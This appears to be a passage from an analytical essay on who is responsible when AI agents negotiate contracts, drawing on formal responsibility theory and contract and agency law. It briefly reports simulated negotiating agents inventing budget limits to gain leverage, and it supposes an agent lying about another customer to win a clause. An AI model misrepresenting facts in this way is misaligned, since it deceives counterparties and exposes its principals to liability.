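Perhaps the two sides' joint goal need not be one that either side would recognise. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent when we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They allow members to have different objectives, and give a market of buyers and sellers as an example.

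Their method compares two causal models. The detailed model contains every member of the group, and the simpler one replaces them with a single agent that has its own goal. The simpler model must make the same predictions as the detailed one, including predictions about what happens when someone intervenes to change the members' circumstances.

A pair of agents can have a goal that neither member has. One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will earn, and the actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly. Neither is trying to maximise the reward itself, but they prove that, in a simple one-step case, an outsider can correctly model the two together as a single agent with that goal.

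Whether this happens depends on how the members interact. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels as if each country were one agent. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, this reduced the error by 88.6% for countries that used median voting but increased it by 9.3% for countries that let a randomly chosen citizen decide.

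We could test the two negotiators in the same way, if we had a goal to attribute to them. Economists have a well-known candidate in John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the managers' limits are what the component is worth to each firm, then a price of p gives the buyer a gain of 60 − p and the supplier a gain of p − 40. The product

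(60 − p)(p − 40)

is largest at p = 50, where it is 100. At the actual price of $52 it is 96, so the prediction is close but not exact. If the purchasing manager raised her ceiling to $70, the predicted price would rise to $55. Suppose someone reran the negotiation hundreds of times with different limits, and the price kept following the midpoint. It would then be useful to treat the pair as one agent whose goal is to maximise this product, even though each AI agent was only trying to help its own side.

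The exclusivity clause might give a different result. Suppose it costs the manufacturer $10 a unit in lost savings and is worth $4 a unit to the supplier. A single agent that cared about both firms' gains would leave the clause out, since it destroys $6 of value on every unit. It could give the supplier the same benefit more cheaply by raising the price. If the AI agents keep including the clause however much it costs, the pair behaves like an agent on price but not on exclusivity.

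Anything counts as an agent if we say that it is equally happy with every outcome, so Jørgensen and colleagues also consider only agents whose policy changes with their circumstances. They prove that no such agent can emerge from members whose policies never change, provided that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts. A script that always asks for $52 and a script that accepts anything up to $55 will therefore never form an agent together, even if they trade smoothly.

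Passing the test would be weaker evidence than it sounds that the pair made a decision. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. If the price reliably follows the midpoint, "the pair aims to share the gains" is a good summary of how the price responds to the managers' limits. But that summary doesn't give the manufacturer's director anyone to ask for reasons, and the pair it describes ceased to exist when the talks ended.

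### Many hands or a collective

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that every responsibility gap produced by AI is one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agency AI has. Either it is a problem of many hands, with responsibility spread over many individuals, or we must give up looking for responsible individuals and accept that collectives can be responsible. In an earlier abstract, *Uncovering the Gap*, Llorca Albareda (2024) writes that if AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should understand them as part of a responsible collective. If they are moral agents without responsibility, or not moral agents at all, the problem is one of many hands.

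The argument is useful against the idea that AI has created a wholly new moral problem. It also seems about right within each firm. Few people think present AI systems can bear responsibility, which leaves the manager, the software company and the developer, whose contributions are hard to separate.

But it leaves out the fact that the two parties to a contract are few enough to trace and need not form a collective agent. When a couple decides to marry, for example, we know that both of them made the decision.

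For the couple, this answer works because each partner intends to marry the other. The two managers, who never spoke, both intended to trade in components, but neither intended exclusivity. If there was a joint decision about the clause, the AI agents made it, so anyone who says that the two sides decided on it together still has to show that those agents can form intentions. A group of computer scientists and logicians has avoided this difficulty by asking what each party to a joint decision could have prevented.

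### A small negotiation as a tree

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, start from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, that a person is responsible for something only if they could have done otherwise. Following other recent work, they read "could have done otherwise" as having a strategy to prevent the outcome. A party has counterfactual responsibility for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

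Naumov and Tao apply this to the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the President authorises a launch and an officer doesn't turn a key, no one is responsible for the failure, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch alone. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap, a term they use for cases where no single party could have prevented the outcome, whether or not the parties can bear moral responsibility. This differs from Matthias's worry about learning machines.

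A contract, like a launch, needs everyone's cooperation. In the shortest possible negotiation, the supplier's agent either offers the component at $52 or walks away. If it makes the offer, the buyer's agent accepts or rejects it. We can draw this as a tree with two forks, one for each agent's move, and three endings.

To find out who has a strategy, we work backwards from the endings. A party can secure an outcome when it is its own move if it can do so on at least one branch, and when it is someone else's move only if it can do so on every branch. At the second fork, the buyer's agent can secure a deal by accepting or secure no deal by rejecting. At the first fork, the supplier's agent can secure no deal by walking away, but it cannot secure a deal, because the buyer's agent might reject the offer. The buyer's agent cannot secure a deal there either, because the supplier's agent might never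 make an offer, but it can secure no deal by planning to reject any offer.

| What happens | Could the supplier's agent have prevented it? | Could the buyer's agent have prevented it? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer accepted | Yes, by walking away | Yes, by rejecting | Both |
| Offer rejected | No | Yes, by accepting | The buyer's agent |
| Supplier's agent walks away | No, since it could not force acceptance | No, since it had no offer to accept | No one |

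So the definition supports the view that the two sides decided together, at least for deals. Each side is responsible for the whole contract. Unlike Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, the definition does not divide responsibility into shares that must add up to 1.

Responsibility for a failed negotiation is less symmetrical and depends on who speaks last. If the buyer's agent makes the offer instead, the supplier's agent is responsible for rejecting it, and no one is responsible if the buyer's agent walks away. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives another example, in which Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition whose rules require a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour. If all three choose their costumes independently and no colours match, no one is responsible for the team's disqualification. If Ann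 chooses first and the men then choose in turn, both men are responsible, because either could have copied her. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible. The order of moves changes who is responsible, even though the three dancers want the same thing in every case.

The table would be the same if the two managers had bargained by telephone. The definitions refer to moves and outcomes, not minds, so the results hold for people and machines alike. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, observes that philosophers invoke such gaps in debates about governments and companies as well as new technologies. A supplier that walks away leaves the same gap whether it is a person or a program. AI adds a separate doubt about whether the party named in the table can bear responsibility at all. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do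 should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

### Dictators and elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao prove that better rules of negotiation can remove the gap only by giving some party, at some point, the power to settle the outcome alone. Their proof covers decisions with two possible outcomes, where everyone knows all the earlier moves. They call a party a dictator at a point in the process if, from there on, it could secure either outcome regardless of what the others do. In an elected dictatorship, every possible path passes through a point where some party is a dictator, though it may be a different party on different paths. A process is free of gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

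An elected dictatorship has no gaps because, whatever happens, somebody could at some point have secured the opposite. The converse, that only elected dictatorships have no gaps, is harder to show, but the small tree contains the main idea. At the first fork, the supplier's agent can prevent a deal but cannot force one. Nobody else can force one either, since two parties can never have the power to force opposite outcomes at the same moment. If the supplier's agent then prevents a deal, the talks end without anybody ever having been able to secure one. The same thing can happen in any process where somebody gains the power to force one outcome before anyone is a dictator.

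After an offer, the buyer's agent is a dictator, because it can choose between a deal and no deal. But if the supplier's agent walks away, there is no dictator. To close this gap, we would have to give somebody the power to impose a sale, which would leave little room for bargaining.

The opposite problem is diffusion of responsibility, where two or more parties are responsible for the same outcome. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study processes with any number of outcomes, in which the parties move in turn and know all earlier moves. They prove that every process without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, meaning that every path leads to a point where one party is a dictator, able to secure any outcome. They also prove that if such a process has only two parties, one of them is a dictator from the start. The second result follows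 from the first because the process can be treated as a game won by whichever party becomes dictator first. One player always has a winning strategy in a two-player game of this kind, so that player can secure any outcome from the start.

No rules about turns can make one side the sole decider while both remain free to refuse. Albayaydh and Zhao proposed such rules, along with fixed moves, for negotiating agents, and these may well help to show when the agents have a deal. An option contract comes closest to creating a sole decider. If the supplier had sold the manufacturer the right to buy at $52 at any time in June, the manufacturer alone would determine whether there was a sale. However, the two firms would first have had to agree on the option, which either could have refused.

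Another solution is to put both sides under one owner. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) show in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* how a gap can disappear when one company takes over moves that used to belong to several. ClawBank was in roughly this position with its logo contract. It owned both agents, so it could have secured or prevented a deal, and there is no puzzle about which side decided.

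Responsibility can be divided even when there is a dictator. Naumov and Tao simplify the US Constitution by treating Congress as one party that can always override the President's veto. Congress is then a dictator in their sense, because it can block a bill by rejecting it or pass it by overriding a veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible, because either could have made the bill law. The restriction to decisions made in turns also matters, because a majority vote by secret ballot has neither a dictator nor any diffusion of responsibility.

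Now suppose the supplier's agent can offer $47, offer $52 or walk away, and the buyer's agent can accept or reject any offer. If the buyer's agent accepts $52, both agents are responsible for that price, because the supplier's agent could have offered $47 and the buyer's agent could have refused. But neither agent is a dictator at any point any longer. Once offered $52, the buyer's agent can choose that price or no deal, but not $47. The supplier's agent cannot secure either price.

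Both agents are responsible for the price being $52, but, oddly, no one is responsible for the manufacturer's failure to get the component for $47. The supplier's agent could not have ensured a sale at $47, because the buyer's agent might have turned it down, and the buyer's agent could not have ensured that the supplier's agent offered that price. Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on how we describe the outcome, as it did with the broad and narrow descriptions of the exclusivity clause.

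The theorem about gaps also fails when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose the two firms have already bound themselves to sign one of three draft contracts. The manufacturer strikes out one draft, and the supplier then picks one of the other two. Either firm could have prevented the draft they end up signing, so there is no gap. But neither could have guaranteed that its favorite draft would be signed, so there is no dictator. Naumov and Tao give a counterexample of the same kind. Real contracts have many possible prices and terms, so the theorem applies directly only to whether there is a deal at all.

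Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees reached a related result in 2018 for groups that vote simultaneously on several criteria, using a different definition of responsibility. Gaps of this kind are called responsibility voids, and "fragmentation" means that different parties are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. Jiang and Naumov report that Braham and van Hees proved that a process with neither voids nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship. The proof does not cover offers and acceptances, but fragmentation describes the supply contract well. The purchasing manager set the ceiling, the supplier's agent introduced exclusivity, and the buyer's agent closed the deal. It may be possible to hold one party responsible for the whole contract only if that party dictated it.

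### What the parties know

The theorems above assume that everyone can see all the earlier moves. The two AI agents saw every offer, but neither saw the instructions that the other side's manager had written. Naumov and Tao also consider cases with hidden information, such as one where Alice holds a long straw and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. If he gets the short straw, he could have prevented that by picking the other one, but we would hardly blame him. Naumov and Tao therefore count a party as responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome and knew how.

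Something similar can happen in a negotiation. Suppose the sales manager had told the supplier's agent to drop exclusivity in return for faster payment but not for a larger order, and the buyer's agent had time for only one counter-offer. Offering faster payment would have secured a contract without the exclusivity clause. The buyer's agent didn't know which offer would work, so it would not be responsible for failing to get that contract. It would still be responsible for the contract it signed, because it knew it could refuse.

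Under these conditions, gap-free processes and elected dictatorships are no longer equivalent. A process still has no gap if every path contains a party that knows how to secure either outcome, but some gap-free processes don't meet this condition. Every path in a gap-free process must contain a party that knows how to secure one outcome and could secure the other, perhaps without knowing how. A process can meet this weaker condition and still have a gap.

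The amendment is narrower than the knowledge condition on responsibility. The purchasing manager knew that if she never sent out an AI agent, it would sign nothing. If we add her instructions to the tree as an earlier move, she counts as having known how to prevent the exclusivity clause, so she is responsible for it even though she did not foresee it. The same reasoning applies to the software company, which knew it could refuse to rent out the agent. Once we include enough earlier moves, almost everyone who could have stopped the agent becomes responsible for every term of the contract.

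### Being able to prevent something and deciding it

Jiang and Naumov begin their paper with a true story that raises a similar doubt. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck. They model the lorry as too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on. On their definition, he alone was responsible, though he certainly didn't decide to have a collision.

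Delegation also separates responsibility from deciding. Naumov and Tao imagine a dean who can decide a matter personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee chooses, because the dean could have kept the decision and made it differently. No committee member is responsible, since none could have guaranteed a different result. But the committee made the decision, so treating whoever is responsible as the one who decided would wrongly pick the dean. Holding the dean responsible is still an attractive way to stop administrators from hiding behind committees.

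Someone can also decide something without being able to prevent it. Frankfurt constructed examples of people who seem responsible although they could not have avoided the outcome. Suppose, similarly, that a fault in the signing service would have turned any rejection by the buyer's agent into an acceptance. The agent weighs the offer of $52, finds it good and accepts, so the fault never takes effect. The agent could not have prevented the deal, but if AI agents can decide anything, it decided to accept.

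So the ability to prevent an outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for having decided on it. Perhaps the clearest case is the supplier's agent that walks away. Under the definition, no one is responsible for the talks failing, although anyone watching would say the supplier's agent ended them.

Other definitions handle this case better. Mohsen and Naumov describe responsibility for "seeing to" an outcome, which belongs to whoever removes the last possibility of avoiding that outcome. Jiang and Naumov discuss a prisoner who needs the support of both a clemency board and a state governor to escape execution. If the board refuses, no one is counterfactually responsible for the execution, because the board could not have guaranteed mercy and the governor cannot overrule the board. But the board saw to it that the prisoner would die. In the same way, the supplier's agent saw to it that there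 was no deal.

This definition also makes sense of the two prices. By offering $52, the supplier's agent removed the last possibility of a deal at $47, so it saw to it that the price would not be $47. By accepting, the buyer's agent saw to it that there was a deal at $52. For a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it seems more accurate to say that one side settled which price was available and the other settled whether there would be a contract at that price than to say that they did everything together.

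It works less well for ordinary haggling. In the invented negotiation, the buyer's agent could have answered the $52 offer with a counter-offer of $51 and no exclusivity clause. By accepting instead, the buyer's agent removed every remaining alternative, and it alone saw to the price and the clause. If the buyer's agent had proposed the same terms and the supplier's agent had accepted, the supplier's agent alone would have seen to them. All the responsibility goes to whichever side speaks last, even if the other side thought of every term.

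Mohsen and Naumov also mention a proposal by Qi Shi that fills some gaps without changing the basic definition. A party has second-order responsibility for an outcome if no one is counterfactually responsible for it, but the party could have ensured that someone would be if it occurred. The supplier's agent could have made an offer. If the talks had then failed, the buyer's agent would have been responsible. So the supplier's agent has second-order responsibility for walking away. This identifies the right party but for a strange reason, since the agent seems responsible because it ended the talks, not because it left no one else to hold responsible.

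A test that List mentions for members of groups does better. It counts an action as a significant contribution if the action is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. An offer and its acceptance are enough for a contract together but not separately, so both sides contributed to the deal. A rejection is enough to prevent a contract whatever the offer was, so only the buyer's agent contributed to that failure. Walking away is also enough to prevent a contract, so the supplier's agent contributed to the failure of talks that it left. Most people would give these answers before hearing any theory.

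The test is still about contribution, and List assumes that the contributions are voluntary and knowing. If AI agents can contribute in that way at all, both plausibly did so to the price of $52, because both could see the price and had instructions about it. The supplier's agent, which proposed the exclusivity clause, is more likely to have contributed to it knowingly and voluntarily than the buyer's agent, which may never have considered what the buyer would give up. The view that the two sides decided together therefore fits the price better than the clause.

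Shared responsibility can also be a safeguard. Mohsen and Naumov recommend designing systems of AI agents so that at least two are responsible for every harmful outcome, because each can then stop the other's mistakes. A bargain already has this structure, since either side can refuse. But this protects the parties only against terms that at least one of them has reason to refuse. The supplier's agent had no reason to stop the manufacturer from giving up its other suppliers. The manufacturer would have wanted its own agent to refuse exclusivity, but that agent's instructions did not mention it.

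## The view that law or agreement settles who answers for a deal

If the manufacturer orders from its second supplier anyway and the first supplier sues, the court will ask whether the parties have a contract and what its terms are. It can answer both questions without knowing whether AI agents can form intentions. On the view that law or agreement settles who answers for a deal, those two questions are the only ones about the exclusivity clause that need answers. Judges and legislators have already made rules for who is responsible, and firms that dislike those rules can often agree on different ones before their agents start to bargain.

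### Why unread terms can bind people

Courts look at people's outward conduct to decide whether they have made a contract. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man signed a document selling his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour had given the buyer reason to take him seriously. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that courts do this to protect reasonable expectations and keep transactions stable. If private intentions counted, anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming not to have meant it. For similar reasons, people who sign a contract without reading it must usually keep to its terms.

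A mistake about a bargain is rarely an excuse either. In the English case of *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats from a farmer after receiving a sample. The trainer wanted old oats and believed these were old, but they were new. The judges held that a mistake about the oats themselves would not release him, even if the farmer had noticed it and kept quiet. He could escape only if he was mistaken about the contract's terms and the farmer knew it, which here meant the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

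Judges applied the same approach to machines long before AI agents existed. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two English cases. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by paying. In a 2007 case, brokers used software that automatically calculated quotes and issued insurance policies. The High Court held that these policies bound the insurers even while the insurers didn't know about them.

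In both examples, however, somebody had chosen the terms. The car park's owner had set the prices, and the insurers had agreed the criteria for a policy. Nobody at either of our firms had chosen exclusivity, so enforcing that clause extends the principle beyond those examples.

### Statutes for contracts that no one reviews

In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states to adopt. Every state except New York has done so, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act covers "electronic agents", which are programs that people use to start or answer transactions without reviewing each one. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract between the parties even if no person knew what the programs were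 doing or reviewed the terms they produced.

That describes the supply contract. In their official comment, the drafters add that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is easy to accept in their example, where a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier's computer whenever conditions fall within limits that someone has programmed, because the carmaker's staff decided in advance when to order. The comment fits the exclusivity clause only in part, since the manufacturer used the machine but nobody had programmed it to give up other suppliers.

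The drafters described an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, but they also thought that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. More than 25 years later, courts have to decide whether a program that acts autonomously is still just a tool.

Section 14 removes only the objection that no human being took part. It leaves everything else to ordinary contract law, including the effect of mistakes. The Act does have a special rule for an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 1,000 widgets instead of 100. If the software offered no chance to correct the mistake, the individual can cancel by acting promptly, returning the goods and keeping no benefit. The purchasing manager couldn't use this rule, because any error was made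 by her own software.

The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute from 2000, covers transactions in interstate and foreign commerce. It prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as the agents' action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tried to fill this gap with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a commentary. A model law has no force until a state enacts it, but it is a good guide to what trade lawyers from many countries could agree on. Article 5 resembles section 14 of the American Act. Article 7 covers attribution, meaning whose act an automated system's output counts as. If the parties have agreed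 on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise the output is attributed to the person who uses the system to produce it.

The manufacturer rents its agent from a software company, which may also seem to fit that description because it could be said to use the system. The commentary lists factors for choosing the person with the strongest link to the action, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The manufacturer deployed the agent, set the ceiling and received the components, so it is clearly the buyer. This holds even though its staff were unaware of the individual steps and were surprised by the result.

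UNCITRAL left the word "decision" out of article 5 "to avoid the implication that automated systems have an independent will". According to the commentary, the system only generates the outcome of a process that a human or corporate "decision maker" has deployed. This is a convenient legal rule, but it assumes the answer to our question instead of arguing for it. Calling the manufacturer the decision maker doesn't show that anyone there considered exclusivity.

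### Two programs and a mistake

The best-known court case about a bargain between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed its own orders to keep the market active, and accounted for about 98% of this kind of trading there. It placed these orders through a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but accidentally failed to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.

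Over the next six days the exchange's list of orders shrank. By 19 April so few orders remained that the exchange's software wrongly classed two traders who had borrowed ether as unable to repay. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.

B2C2, an English firm, also traded on the exchange through a program that normally set its prices from other people's orders. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, realised that the program would stall if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. When the orders ran out, the fallback took effect, and B2C2's offers eventually became the cheapest on the exchange. In 13 trades that no person had approved, the two traders paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

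Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms described a completed order as irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two traders had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term can undo a contract if the other side actually knew of it, or if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 had known that the trades were taking place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

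Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's state of mind. Both sides' programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority reasoned that a program's output could therefore be traced back to what its programmer had in mind. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They would also have counted anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trades, because otherwise a firm could discover that its counterparts were in error and quietly leave its program running.

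The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program working, never saw a real possibility that anyone would pay it, and had been opportunistic but not sinister. The majority agreed that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. Quoine had asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, where the mistake would have been obvious. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had kept no right to review the results.

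Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so under this test B2C2 could not have kept its windfall.

Lord Mance's test seems better suited to language models. The majority's test depends on a close connection between what a programmer had in mind and what the program later does. That connection is missing for the supplier's request for exclusivity, because the developer trained the model without thinking about components and the sales manager wrote only a price floor. A court could look instead to whoever wrote the prompt, but it might learn very little, since the manager had not thought about exclusivity. The majority tied their reasoning to deterministic programs, so a later court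 could distinguish the case without overruling it.

But the majority had good reason to be cautious. If courts judge a deal by how it looks afterwards, every disappointed party has an incentive to call its bad bargain an obvious error. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but most bad contracts are far less clear-cut.

UNCITRAL's optional article 8, on unexpected actions by automated systems, comes closer to Lord Mance than to the majority. When a system's action is attributed to one party, the other party cannot rely on it if the first party could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the first did not expect it. Neither condition requires a court to determine what a programmer was thinking. The two traders would have had a much better argument under this rule. But the article applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties",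 and B2C2 could have pointed out that everyone on the exchange had accepted terms that made completed orders irreversible.

### Tools or legal agents

Companies have also tried to blame their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

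The sum was small and tribunal rulings of this kind do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Air Canada chose to answer customers through a chatbot, and a customer had no way to tell which parts of its website to believe. However, the chatbot gave wrong information about existing terms and did not negotiate or agree to new ones.

Deborah DeMott, the sole reporter, or lead drafter, of the standard American restatement of agency law, gives the theory behind such results in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) reviews her article and largely agrees with it. A legal agent must be a person who consents to the role. The agent also owes loyalty to the principal and can be liable for losses, so it needs assets of its own. An AI agent has no legal capacity and cannot meet these requirements. DeMott calls it "an instrumentality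 created by its developer and deployed by its user". Its complexity and degree of independence make no legal difference.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) also concludes that current AI agents cannot form a true agency relationship, because they cannot consent to one.

DeMott still thinks that parts of agency law, such as apparent authority, could be useful by analogy. Suppose a firm gives a human buyer an office, a title and business cards, but privately forbids her to sign anything worth more than $10,000. If she signs a contract for $50,000, the firm may still have to honour it, because its conduct led the seller to believe she had the power to sign. Similarly, a firm that presents an AI agent as its negotiator could not escape a deal by pointing to private instructions that the agent ignored.

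Mik has two objections to applying apparent authority to AI agents. First, if AI agents are tools, the doctrine is unnecessary, because the user of a tool is responsible for what it does anyway. Second, the doctrine may not fit the facts. It protects a third party who reasonably believes that one person is acting for another, so the third party must see two entities, and Mik doubts that a customer on Amazon's website distinguishes the company from its shopping bot. The doctrine is even harder to apply when both sides are AI agents, because it is unclear who holds the belief.

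In the supply contract, no person at the supplier believed anything about whether the manufacturer's agent had authority to agree to exclusivity. The supplier might reply that when its sales manager sent her agent to deal with the manufacturer's, she believed the manufacturer would stand by whatever its agent signed. That is plausible, and a court might find this general belief sufficient. But the argument stretches a doctrine about what a particular person was led to think, and treating the agent as a tool reaches the same result more simply.

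The other doctrine is imputed knowledge, under which a principal counts as knowing facts that its legal agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. DeMott suggests that applying this to AI could simplify litigation, because outsiders find it hard to prove what a firm knew. Mik urges caution, because the doctrine was made for human memories and it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows" from its parameters. The law might also treat a firm as knowing everything its AI agent has processed or could have inferred.

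Imputed knowledge could matter a great deal to a contract between two AI agents. Suppose the supplier's agent had written in its private reasoning, "The buyer doesn't seem to realise what exclusivity will cost," and nobody at the supplier saw this. If the agent's knowledge counts as the supplier's, the supplier knew that the manufacturer had overlooked something, and the manufacturer has some basis for a defence under a rule like article 8. If it does not count, a firm could benefit from errors its agent noticed without being treated as knowing about them. That seems a good reason to impute at least what an agent has written down, which avoids Mik's worry about searching its parameters.

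### Legal intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay accept that AI systems are not persons but rely more on agency law than DeMott does. They argue that legal intent is a way to assign responsibility and has never described what goes on in someone's mind. Courts treat companies as having intentions and infer a defendant's purpose from conduct. For them, the useful question is when it makes sense to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purpose. The responsibility then falls on the people or firms behind the system.

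In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, two AI agents bargained under broad mandates and without a contract template. One had to keep the cost low, preserve flexibility and obtain the source code. The other had to raise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the rounds allowed, and the agents produced terms that had not been in their prompts. Without being told to, they also invented budget limits and cost constraints to strengthen their positions.

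Gervais and Nay think such results strengthen the case for holding the principal to the deal. Human agents surprise their principals too, and someone who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. A principal who gives an agent more freedom bears more of that risk. The experiment is a simulation and can't show who ought to bear a risk, but it makes it harder for a firm to argue that an unfamiliar term was unforeseeable.

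Their approach and DeMott's usually lead to the same party, but might produce different results on exclusivity. A human legal agent has actual authority to do only what they can reasonably believe the principal wants. An employee told to buy components for no more than $60 might well think that a two-year commitment exceeded her authority and ask first. If courts apply that standard to an AI agent, the manufacturer could argue that the clause was unauthorised. The supplier would then have to rely on apparent authority, with the difficulties that Mik describes. If courts treat the agent as a tool, the manufacturer has no such argument, because the question of authority doesn't arise for a tool.

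Under agency law, the purchasing manager would also have limited time to object. A principal can ratify an unauthorised act by accepting its benefits while knowing the important facts. The deliveries she took before she discovered the clause would not count as ratification. If she kept taking components at $52 for months afterwards without protest, a court might well conclude that the manufacturer had ratified the whole contract.

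### Whether the exclusivity clause would stand

The manufacturer would probably lose. The lack of human review is no defence under section 14 or article 5, and the rules on attribution assign the agent's actions to the manufacturer as the agent's user. Its only remaining argument would rest on the law on mistakes and unexpected actions.

Under article 8, a court would first ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have expected its agent to agree to exclusivity. The commentary tells courts to consider the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. It also describes an action as unexpected if the party, had it known, would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. The manager can fairly argue that exclusivity fits this description. If it cost her $10 a unit in lost savings, the true cost was $62 a unit, more than she was willing to pay.

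The second condition is harder to meet. The supplier did not know about her ceiling, her other supplier or her savings. A supplier that offers a lower price in return for loyalty, and sees the customer accept, has no obvious reason to suspect an error. *Smith v Hughes* supports the same conclusion, since the manufacturer was not mistaken about what the contract promised but had not considered whether that was worth having.

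The manufacturer might win if its agent had instead promised to buy every component the firm uses from this supplier for 20 years, in return for 10 cents off each unit. No sensible buyer would agree to that, and any sensible seller would know it. Article 8 would probably protect the manufacturer, and Lord Mance's reasonable trader would have seen the mistake too.

A lie could also change the result. Suppose the supplier's agent had won the clause by falsely claiming that another customer was about to buy its whole stock. A buyer can often cancel a contract that it made because of a false statement of fact, and Gervais and Nay point out that principals generally answer for misrepresentations within an agent's authority. The supplier could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to lie. It also could not blame its software if the clause broke competition law, which sometimes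 forbids a powerful supplier to tie up its customers. Under article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system does not excuse a party from a legal duty.

### Recovering the loss from someone else

A firm that has to honour a bad contract may still be able to recover its loss from whoever supplied the AI agent. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law. Gabison and Xian explain why they are contentious. Users are often badly placed to find defects in an AI agent and may be unable to fix them, which is a reason to hold providers strictly liable (liable even without fault). Providers answer that they cannot predict how customers will use an agent, and so cannot estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian recommend that courts and legislators first clarify the parties' rights, and that providers and users then divide the risk by contract.

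They also discuss liability for negligently selecting or supervising an agent. This liability would do little to help the manufacturer, because it protects third parties from a careless principal, and the manufacturer is the principal.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive looks more promising at first. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. In difficult technical cases, courts can presume the defect or the causal link.

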